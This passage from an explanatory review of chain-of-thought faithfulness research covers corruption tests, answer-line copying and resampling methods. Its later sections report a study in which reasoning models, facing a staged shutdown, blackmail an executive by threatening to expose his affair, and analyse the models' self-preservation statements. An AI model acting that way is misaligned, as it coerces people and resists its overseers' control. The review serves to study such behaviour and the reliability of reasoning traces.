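- N = 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01
- S = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60
- TTS = ½(0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305

A test of necessity alone would give the sentence 0.01 and suggest that the model ignored it.

Without the absolute values, this average is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It is the average amount a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could join. Here the first sentence gets 0.575 and the second gets 0.305, which add up to 0.88, the full difference between 0.98 and 0.10.

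The difference between the two terms, N − S = −0.59, is the interaction between the sentences, calculated like the interaction between question and chain. A negative interaction means the sentences can replace each other, and a positive one means they have more effect together. The average of the two terms doesn't show the interaction, because a step with both terms at 0.305 gets the same score without any overlap. A study has to report the two terms separately to detect overdetermination. Zhao and colleagues plot both and find that they often differ for the same step.

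The first copy of a result will also tend to score higher than a later copy. When the researchers score Ana's first sentence, there are no earlier steps to alter and they have cut off the second sentence, so nothing in the chain can make up for the error.

### How many steps score near zero?

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the chain for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer, but Kimi-K2.6, the largest, did not have the fewest.

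A few steps had most of the influence. When a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved problems from AIME, a harder competition, the average step scored about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps alternated throughout the chain. Most of the low-scoring steps on MATH were calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work.

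The researchers also removed many steps together and gave the shortened chain back to the model. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is better evidence than single deletions, which leave the other copy in place when a result appears twice. It shows that the model didn't need the low-scoring steps to get the answer from the remaining text, though it may have needed them to write that text.

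The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. On MATH, the model's chains shrank from 732 to 488 tokens while accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the reduction was one-third. On GSM8K, the chains shrank from 349 to 279 tokens and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The model evidently learned to manage with less text, but this doesn't show how it used the longer chains before training.

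### Unused or only redundant?

Some low-scoring steps seem to be unused. Zhao and colleagues describe cases in which errors in the earlier steps lead the model to a wrong answer, even though a correct check follows. If the check had only been redundant, the model should have used it to reach the right answer once the earlier steps were wrong.

A step can also score low because the model can answer the question without a chain. The method never alters the question, so in that case every step scores close to zero. The accuracy objection therefore applies to single steps too.

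Changing the numbers in earlier steps can also leave the answer stated in the text. One of the paper's examples of a decorative step is a check in a trigonometry problem. Altering the check changed the answer's probability by less than a billionth, whether the earlier steps were intact or had their numbers altered. But those steps had already reached the answer, cot x, which contains no number to change. Because the altered context still stated the answer, the sufficiency term could hardly have detected any use of the check.

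Because the researchers demand an answer right after the sentence being tested, the score misses any influence that sentence has through later steps. For example, "First find the total number of pens" contains no result, but it may lead the model to write the multiplication next. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path, and describe the score as a probe rather than a definitive account of the model's reasoning.

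They do have evidence that the sufficiency term adds something. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference to the states of altered steps to make the model use those steps, or subtracted it to make the model disregard them. In one test, this changed 38% of answers when they had chosen the steps by the full score, and 10% when they had used the necessity term alone. In the other test, the figures were 62.5% and 41.6%. The full score therefore seems better at finding steps that the model treats differently internally.

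Another way to handle redundancy is to find a group of steps that is enough to produce the answer without the others. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) searches for the shortest such group, from which no single step can be removed. This avoids dismissing both copies of a repeated result, since one of them has to stay in the group.

The amount of redundancy also varies with what counts as a step and how hard the problem is. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found 51% redundancy when it divided chains into sentences, 46% with numbered steps and 33% with paragraphs. Redundancy was 58% on easy problems and 34% on hard ones. A reported share of redundant steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit and the difficulty of the problems.

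### Do the last steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed a measure called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). They put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and measure how much less strongly the model favours the correct answer. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The model's preference for the correct answer is

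LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / σ

where σ is the average spread of the model's logits on unaltered chains. NLDD is the percentage by which the error reduces this preference:

NLDD = 100 × (LD clean − LD corrupt) / |LD clean|

If the error reduces LD from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If LD falls to −1, so that a wrong token now scores higher than the correct one, NLDD is 125. If LD rises to 5, NLDD is −25, because the error made the model favour the correct answer more strongly.

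Ye and colleagues introduced σ to make models comparable, but it cancels out of the formula because it is the same constant in both values of LD. Only the division by the clean value makes the scores comparable. For answers longer than one token, Ye and colleagues use only the first token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, this can miss a change from 29 to 28, because both begin with 2.

The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and only chains that led to correct answers. On GSM8K, the average NLDD was about 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up creatures, the averages were 21, 84 and −52, in the same order. Gemma answered 99% of those puzzles correctly, and its negative score means that errors in its chain increased its preference for the right answer.

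The paper's main finding is a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain, after which further steps add little or even do harm. The horizon is the position where an error has the largest average effect. Across the nine combinations of model and task, it ranges from 63% to 100% of the chain, and it falls between 70% and 85% in only three. In two of the nine, the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. For Gemma on PrOntoQA, NLDD was −22.9 at the horizon and reached −120.2 beyond it, so the horizon there is only the position where errors helped least.

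Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. This only partly conflicts with the finding above, because the horizon is itself a peak that usually comes late in the chain. The two papers disagree mainly about the last few steps, and differences in their methods can explain much of that disagreement.

Suppose Ana's chain ends with "36 − 7 = 29. She has 29 pens left." If a researcher puts an error only in the last sentence, the model can still get 29 from the sentence before, so NLDD is low. For the True-Thinking Score, the researcher also tests the last sentence after altering the earlier 29. The last sentence is then the only one with the right answer, so it may score highly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low NLDD can mean either that the model relied little on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

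The baselines may differ too. Zhao and colleagues compare two chains that stop at the same step. Ye and colleagues describe comparing the corrupted chain with the clean one, which apparently keeps all its steps. If so, corrupting an early step also removes every step after it, which raises the scores of early steps relative to late ones. The two studies share one dataset, GSM8K, and no models, so their published results aren't enough to determine how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

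A model can also have a late horizon without needing the chain up to that point. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cut steps from the end of correct chains written by four reasoning models. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, more than 60% of the steps could be removed before the model lost the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and question set, the typical chain needed only its first step. A late error can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without the late steps, so the step where an error does most damage doesn't reliably show where a chain can safely end.

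### Replacing a step with text from another chain

Changing a number leaves most of a step intact. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead replaced whole steps with text from the reasoning chains for other questions, to test whether a model still uses the steps it writes after it has apparently settled on an answer.

They flag such steps by comparing the model's internal states with its text. At the end of each step, they use the logit lens, which converts the internal state directly into token probabilities, to get the probability of the correct answer. If it is above 0.3, they treat the model as committed to that answer. They also check whether the answer has appeared in the chain yet. They flag a step, calling it "confabulated", if only one of these is true and the probability has changed by less than 0.02 from the neighbouring step.

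Typically this means the model has reached the answer but not yet written it. The definition also covers the reverse case, in which the answer appears in the chain but the internal reading stays low. Flagged steps accounted for 58% of the mismatches the researchers detected across nine models.

For the replacement test, they used 1,733 chains in which flagged steps were the only type of mismatch. They replaced one flagged step with text of the same length from a flagged step in another chain, and kept everything else. They then repeated the swap at a nearby step and at a random unflagged step of the same chain:

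| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flagged step | −0.002 |
| Nearby step | −0.020 |
| Random unflagged step | −0.021 |

Replacing a flagged step barely lowered accuracy, and the difference from the other two was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.039 and 0.028). Li and colleagues conclude that the models actively ignore the flagged steps. But replacing even a random step with text about a different problem lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Nearly all steps look dispensable in this test, probably because the rest of the chain, including any later statement of the answer, stays in place. The result supports a small difference between flagged and other steps, but it doesn't show whether the models ignored the flagged steps or found the same information elsewhere.

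The average also hides large differences between question sets. On PrOntoQA, replacing a flagged step reduced accuracy by 8.8 points. Each inference in PrOntoQA depends closely on the one before, so a step can matter even when the probability of the answer has stopped changing. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, the same replacement raised accuracy by 9.7 points. Replacing text that a model ignores should not change its accuracy, so the models were evidently still using some of the flagged steps on these two sets.

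## Do corruption tests find the reasoning, or only the place where the answer is written?

Many of the chains that researchers corrupt end with a line stating the answer. Ana's chain would then read "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29. The answer is 29." If a researcher corrupts the end of this chain, the model may go wrong only because it copies the altered last line, which makes the end look like the most important part of the reasoning. Garcia (2026) measured how much of the effect comes from this copying in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

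### Removing the answer line

Garcia used the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, so the models read chains they had not written. Garcia divided each chain into thirds and corrupted every step in one third, for example by adding one to its numbers or swapping plus for minus. The model then read the question and the whole chain and gave its answer. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

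| | Intact chain | Errors in first third | Errors in middle third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Without answer line | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 0.760 with the answer line and by 0.040 without it. The calculations in that third contained errors both times, so most of the original drop came from the answer line. Without the answer line, errors in the middle third lowered accuracy the most, by 0.063.

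Garcia describes this as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but the accuracies reported for chains with the answer line come from a set of 100. Also, the reported p-value of 0.022 is from a test of only whether the remaining drop of 0.040 differs from zero. The difference is large enough that neither point threatens the conclusion for this model.

The result held on MATH, where the reference solutions end with the answer in a box. Errors in the last third reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.06 with the box, and from 0.54 to 0.51 without it. But Qwen3-8B, which reasoned further before answering, got all 100 GSM8K problems right whichever third contained errors, even with the answer line in place.

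Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced it with the neutral sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a stray minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. With a different sentence, its accuracy on intact chains still fell from 0.61 to 0.27. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems the model solved both with and without the line. On these, the accuracy lost to errors in the last third of the chain fell from 0.974 with the line to 0.105 without it. This subset leaves out every problem the model could solve only with the answer line.

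Garcia also built 60 synthetic problems whose chains never state the answer. The first steps turn the quantities in the question into named variables, and the later steps calculate with them. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) scored 0.80 with intact chains, 0.03 with errors in the first third, 0.72 with errors in the middle and 0.70 with errors in the last third.

Garcia reads this reversal as further evidence that corruption tests locate the answer text. But the first third of these chains contains the values that the later steps need, not the answer, so here the test seems to have found reasoning that the model used.

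### Which tests are affected?

Garcia presents the GSM8K result as a re-analysis of the 2023 procedure of Lanham and colleagues. But Lanham and colleagues regenerated the rest of the chain after inserting each mistake, so the model had no old answer line to copy. The copying confound applies more directly to studies that alter a step and keep the later text.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) also used regeneration. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some edits to the harder tasks stated a wrong answer outright, which brings back the same confound. But when the edits changed only numbers, the error still carried through in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Models can therefore depend on a written step when there is no answer line to copy, at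 least on problems that are hard for them.

### Correct steps with a wrong stated answer

In the conflicting-answer test, Garcia kept the correct steps and changed only the stated answer. Ana's chain would become "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29. The answer is 31." The follow rate is the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong answer stated in the chain.

| Model | Accuracy with correct answer line | Accuracy with wrong answer line | Follow rate |
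|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Garcia reports a range of 0.63 to 1.00 for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but this leaves out Phi-3-mini. The rate for Qwen 2.5-7B is 1.00 if stray minus signs are ignored and 0.30 if only exact matches count. The model never gave the correct answer under either rule.

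The models often followed the wrong answer line on problems they could have solved from the steps. In one run without an answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% of problems right. When Garcia added a strongly worded wrong answer to the same chains, the model followed it 87% of the time.

The position of the wrong answer matters too. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the chain and in 2% when it came in a header before the question. The effect also occurs when answers are words rather than numbers. Qwen 2.5-3B followed 76% of wrong answers on commonsense questions. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong answer in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the trained version on the same problems.

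In a separate experiment, Garcia combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines. Qwen 2.5-3B had these accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted steps | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the steps. Corrupting the steps causes a drop of only 0.05 when the answer line is correct, but 0.38 when it is wrong, so the steps do influence the answer. A correct answer line hides most of that influence, as happens with two copies of a result. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.01 and 0.31.

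### Do larger models copy less?

The figures in the longer table mix different sets of problems and differently worded answer lines. When Garcia used the same procedure throughout, the follow rate was 0.59 for Qwen 2.5-7B, 0.06 for the 14B version and 0.01 for the 32B version. The 32B version followed the wrong line about 1% of the time even on the 70 problems it couldn't solve without a chain, so it was not simply answering from the question. But Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, which are about the size of the 14B version, had much higher rates, so size is not the only factor.

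The answer line can distort a corruption test even if the model rarely follows it when it's wrong. For Qwen 2.5-14B, errors in the last third of the text caused a drop of 0.17 with the answer line and 0.02 without it. Garcia concludes that this distortion disappears at 32 billion parameters, but the only evidence is that the model of that size rarely follows a wrong answer line. Garcia reports corruption results for that model only without the answer line.

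A larger model may also resist a wrong answer line and still benefit from a correct one. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on its own chains for competition problems. Masking the correct answer wherever it appeared reduced accuracy from 91% to 73%. Inserting a false answer, up to three times as often as the true one, had no effect. But the true answer was still in the text, so this test was easier than Garcia's.

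Some very large models do adopt a wrong result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models often did so even when the steps were correct. They found this on a small set of problems, many of which involved multiplying or adding very long numbers. A large model can easily check the last line of a GSM8K solution, but may have to rely on a result that is harder to check. If so, the low follow rate at 32 billion parameters may not hold on harder problems, even for larger models.

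### Undecided while writing, copied when reading

A model that copies a stated answer has not necessarily decided on that answer early. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own reasoning chains for 200 GSM8K problems and forced an answer after each step. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full chain. Of the problems it eventually solved, the model answered only 3.5% correctly after the first step. The figure for Qwen 2.5-7B was 4.1%.

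Forced answers can underestimate what a model has already worked out, but probes support the same conclusion. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which probes could identify the final answer 18% of the time before the chain and at least 95% of the time within it. The paper's own tests also found no sign that the model had computed the intermediate result before it started writing.

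These findings are compatible with copying because they concern different stages. While the model writes, it has to calculate 36 before it can calculate 29. Once the chain says "The answer is 29", it can copy that line without repeating the calculation:

steps → answer line → final answer

A test that alters the steps but keeps the answer line therefore measures only the steps' direct effect.

### Does this apply to a model's own chains?

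Garcia repeated the conflicting-answer test on chains that Qwen 2.5-3B had written itself. For the 147 problems the model had solved, Garcia kept its steps and added a wrong answer line. The follow rate was 0.69, not significantly different from the 0.63 with reference solutions. Garcia did not repeat the other experiments on self-written chains or test larger models on their own chains.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) let three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write freely, and their final answers matched the last number in the chain of thought 96–97% of the time. This would also happen if a model finished its calculation before answering, so Liu's interventions are better evidence. Replacing the answer in the chain with a wrong number hurt Qwen 2.5-1.5B more than cutting the chain just before the answer. Of the problems it had previously got right, the model solved only 8% with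 the wrong number and 40% with the chain cut.

Liu found much less copying in larger models. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted a wrong number at the end of the chain only 9.5% of the time, far less often than in Garcia's test. However, Liu added the wrong number after a step that still gave the correct answer, while Garcia replaced the correct answer line.

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) studied chains written by newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Removing the sentences that stated the answer lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on three sets of multiple-choice questions. As more text was cut from the end of the chain, accuracy fell gradually, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed. The useful information in these chains was evidently spread through the text.

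This shows that the models didn't need the answer line, but not that they would ignore a wrong one. In Garcia's first experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B did almost as well without the line, but still followed most of the wrong answer lines it was given.

### Three controls for corruption tests

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts parts of a chain:

1. **Question-only baseline.** Check that the model is significantly more accurate with the chain than without it. If it isn't, the model may be answering from the question alone.
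2. **Description of the format.** Report where the chains state the answer, and whether it is always in the same place.
3. **Sweep over all positions.** Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the answer always appears in the same place, Garcia recommends repeating the sweep without it.

Suppose a researcher has 200 problems like Ana's, each with a chain that ends in "The answer is X." The model solves 15% from the question alone and 92% with the chain, so it passes the first control. The second shows that every chain has an answer line at the end, so the researcher runs the sweep both ways. These accuracies are invented:

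| | Intact chain | Errors in first third | Errors in middle third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Without answer line | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

When the answer line is included, errors in the last third cause a drop of 0.67, and the earlier steps seem almost irrelevant. When it is removed, errors in the last third cause a drop of only 0.05, while errors in the first third cause a drop of 0.28. The researcher can conclude that the model mostly copied the answer line when it was there and relied on the early steps otherwise.

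The small effect of 0.05 doesn't prove that the model ignored the last calculation, because the model could redo the subtraction from the intact "3 × 12 = 36" and the 7 in the question.

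## What changes if the model rewrites the step itself?

Most of the edits described so far insert words that the model did not choose. In resampling, the model writes the replacement itself. A researcher deletes a step and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point, often 100 times. Each finished continuation is called a rollout. The researcher compares the final answers in these rollouts with those in a second batch of rollouts that keep the step.

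Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to study why models choose blackmail in a staged scenario. The two lead authors had developed the basic measures on math problems in an earlier study, which also compared resampling with two measures taken from inside the model.

### Three scores for one sentence

In the math study, the researchers scored each sentence in three ways. Each score is the KL divergence between two distributions of final answers.

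- Forced-answer importance compares the forced answers just before the sentence with those just after it.
- Resampling importance compares rollouts in which the model rewrites the sentence with rollouts that keep it.
- Counterfactual importance makes the same comparison but counts only the rewrites that differ in meaning from the original.

The formula for the last of these is

importance = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over all answers a

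where P is the distribution of answers after a different sentence and Q is the distribution with the original sentence in place.

Suppose Ana's chain opens with "First find the total number of pens." With that sentence, 80% of rollouts end in 29 and 20% in some wrong number. With a different opening, the split is 50/50. Then

importance = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

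A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. The score doesn't show the direction of a change, so a sentence that lowered the share of correct answers from 50% to 20% would also get 0.22. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the score to 0.19. If every rollout with the original sentence gives the same answer and some rollouts without it give a different one, the formula divides by zero, so the researcher has to smooth the counts first.

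Filtering for meaning matters because a model often writes much the same sentence again. Suppose 80% of the new openings also tell the model to find the total and lead to the 80/20 split, while the rest lead to 50/50. Without the filter, the rewritten batch splits 74/26 and the score falls from 0.22 to 0.01. The unfiltered score therefore underestimates the sentence's importance in this example, although in the math study, the researchers say it may overestimate the importance of sentences the model tends to repeat.

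A score of 0.01 is also no more than chance would produce, since two batches of 100 rollouts from the same 50/50 distribution differ by about 0.01 nats on average. If only ten rewrites pass the filter, the average difference rises to about 0.055 nats. The researchers warn that their filtered score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rewrites differ in meaning.

### Planning or calculation?

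The math study used 20 chains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for 10 problems from MATH, with 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. About a third were calculations, 16% stated a plan, and 14% expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

Calculations ranked highest when measured by forced answers, but well below planning and uncertainty, which ranked highest, when measured by counterfactual importance. Planning and uncertainty also ranked above calculation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of the model. The researchers call sentences with an outsized influence "thought anchors".

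One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how the two rankings can differ. The model first calculates 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model then questions this result and suggests converting the number to decimal instead. That suggestion had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. The model goes on to calculate that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits, identifies the contradiction with its earlier answer, and eventually finds the reason.

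When the researchers made the model rewrite the suggestion, it sometimes proposed the decimal route again and sometimes went back to converting digits one at a time. Of the five rewrites they list, two led to the right answer, and in both the model began converting the number. Forcing the model to answer right after the suggestion doesn't reveal these differences, because it has not yet converted anything and is no better able to answer than it was before the suggestion.

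Calculations show the reverse pattern. A forced answer may change as soon as the model has written "3 × 12 = 36", because it now has a result it lacked. But if the researcher deletes that line and lets the model continue, the model will almost certainly redo the multiplication and reach the same answer, so the line scores close to zero.

Both rankings are therefore valid, but they measure different things. Forced answers show which sentences supply information that the model can immediately turn into an answer, while resampling shows where the chain could have gone another way. A sentence the model needs can still get a low resampling score, because the model may reliably write it again.

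Position also explains part of the ranking. Sentences that set up the problem come early and score fairly high, checks come mostly in the second half and score lower, and statements of the final answer come last and score lowest. More of the chain can change after an early sentence, so comparisons are safest between categories that occur at similar points.

The ranking also seems to depend on the subject. In a five-day student project, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to legal reasoning and found that the important sentences were mainly those that recalled facts, not those that made plans. The project is too small to settle the matter. If the difference is real, it may be because the answer in a legal case depends mainly on which facts the model recalls, while in a math problem the harder choice is usually how to reach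 the solution.

### Effects on later sentences

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. The researchers convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, then measure the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If some sentence in a rollout scores at least 0.8 against a later sentence from the original chain, that later sentence counts as having reappeared. The effect is the difference between two rates:

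effect of i on j = share of rollouts containing j when i stays − share containing j when the model rewrites i

One example problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. After calculating the difference, the model wrote that the number seemed large, which raised the chance of five later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. Some effects were negative; adding up the total number of 4s lowered the chance of a later recount by 0.22.

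### Does attention pick out the same sentences?

The researchers compared these effects with how much attention each sentence receives. For every attention head, they averaged the attention that each sentence gets from later sentences, leaving out the four nearest. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and found them using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets from receiver heads.

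For the second internal measure, the researchers block attention to one sentence and record how far the model's predictions move in each later sentence. In the binary-digits problem, this linked the doubt about the first answer to the point where the model noticed the contradiction, and that point to its search for an explanation.

The mean rank correlations with resampling were weak:

| Internal measure | Mean correlation with resampling |
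|---|---|
| Attention received through receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Attention blocking | 0.20 |
| Attention blocking, nearby sentences only | 0.34 |

The two internal measures correlated with each other at 0.19.

The researchers read these results as convergence and say their methods give a consistent picture of the chain's structure. The correlation between attention received and resampling was positive in 18 of 20 chains, but it was weak. If the scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that the two methods agree on which of two sentences matters more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.34 would raise that to only about 61%.

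These correlations are also weak evidence about the final answer, because they compare effects on later sentences. The measures only partly match across sentence categories. Receiver heads attended strongly to planning and uncertainty sentences, as resampling would suggest, but also to checks, which had low counterfactual importance.

The methods will likely disagree somewhat even if they all work, because attention blocking mostly measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling measures its total effect. Chance variation in the rollouts also weakens any correlation between their results. As the researchers acknowledge, models are never trained with attention to part of a text blocked, so some of the shift in a model's predictions may come from the unusual input.

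Attention alone doesn't show that a model's answer depends on the text it attends to, so the researchers also disabled receiver heads. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, compared with 37% when they disabled the same number of other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was small: accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for other heads. *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a small test on one problem, found no significant effect from disabling receiver heads in Qwen3-14B. Receiver heads may be somewhat more important than other heads, but the evidence doesn't show that measuring their attention can replace resampling.

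### Blocking attention at a single decision

Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, objects that a model often writes a very different chain after an edit, which makes the two chains hard to compare. Chang instead keeps the original chain and finds up to eight tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain, meaning that its probabilities were spread over several next tokens, its top two candidates were close, or its predictions changed markedly from just before the token to just after. Chang then blocks attention from each of these tokens to an earlier stretch of 16 tokens, and measures whether the model's predictions move towards or away from the direction the chain took.

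In four small reasoning models, the top 5% of these stretches accounted for 23–28% of the total influence. On 355 of 500 MATH problems, blocking had a stronger effect at the selected tokens than at random ones. This supports Chang's selection of decision points, but the score measures influence on the chain's direction rather than its answer. The blocked text can also still affect the decision through the tokens in between. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to later work, so it is unclear whether the two methods would pick the same sentences.

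### When a deleted idea comes back

Rewriting one sentence may change little because the model expresses the same idea a few lines later. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether the idea matters at all. Macar and colleagues ran into this problem in a scenario adapted from Anthropic research. An AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

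To measure how persistently an idea returns, the researchers define a sentence's resilience:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model write on from there.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, delete the new sentence and everything after it, and repeat from that point.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survived.

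A stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula as before but counts only rollouts in which the idea appears in neither the replacement nor anything after it.

The experiment covered four open reasoning models with 32 billion to over 200 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took 20 chains that had led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model classified each rollout's outcome on a scale from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also classified each sentence of the chain by type, such as planning, finding leverage over Kyle, or self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

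Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. With two about equally likely outcomes, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, less than chance alone would produce between two batches of 100 rollouts. Planning sentences scored higher on this stricter measure, although ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every category.

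Macar and colleagues conclude that the blackmail comes from finding leverage and making plans, and that the statements about survival are closer to after-the-fact rationalisation. The second claim has better support. A rollout that never contains the idea of threatening Kyle can hardly end in a threat to Kyle, so the stricter score almost guarantees that such plans will look important. The score doesn't favour survival statements in this way, and the researchers also found that inserting self-preservation sentences into chains had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

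The result is still about the sentences the model writes and doesn't establish its motives. Every rollout begins with emails announcing the wipe and instructions to consider what the situation means for the assistant's ability to pursue its goals. If the model acts to avoid the wipe, it can take that reason from the prompt whether or not it writes the reason down, so this is another case of overdetermination, with the prompt as the second source. Macar and colleagues accept that their evidence isn't definitive about self-preservation, because they observe only the model's text, which may not match its internal states.

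### Sentences the model would have written

Resampling can also add a chosen idea to a chain. The researchers wanted to know whether doubt, ethical concerns or a suggested alternative would deter a model from blackmail. For on-policy edits, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those that expressed the intended idea. For off-policy edits, they inserted handwritten sentences, sentences from another model, or sentences that the same model had written in a different chain.

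Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while on-policy sentences changed it more and in some cases eliminated it. Results were similar in a second scenario, in which models reported private information to others. Off-policy sentences still had less effect when they were chosen from those to which the model assigned high probability, so high probability alone doesn't make a sentence fit its context.

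The researchers also classified what the model did in the text immediately after the inserted sentence. The rates for blackmail and for MATH problems were quite different:

| Inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Plan changed, blackmail | Ignored, MATH | Plan changed, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 25% | 65% | 9% | 65% |
| From another model | 26% | 64% | 24% | 50% |
| Same model, other chain | 28% | 62% | 23% | 49% |
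| On-policy | 11% | 67% | 32% | 55% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence and continued as before.

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but the difference in changed plans was small. On math problems, it ignored on-policy sentences the most and handwritten ones the least. On-policy sentences still had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. On-policy edits therefore have a clear advantage for decisions, but a much less clear one for math.

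The sentences differed in content as well as origin. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about getting Kyle's passcode from his lover. A specific objection may work better than a vague one no matter who wrote it. To separate the effects of origin and specificity, a researcher would have to write equally specific objections by hand.

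These results matter for the corruption tests because most of them use off-policy edits. A model that ignores an inserted mistake may do so because the text is unlike its own, so the test can underestimate how much the model relies on its own sentences. But on-policy tests can cover only text the model might write. If a model never miscalculates 3 × 12, resampling can't show what would happen if it did.

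### Moving a chain away from its hint

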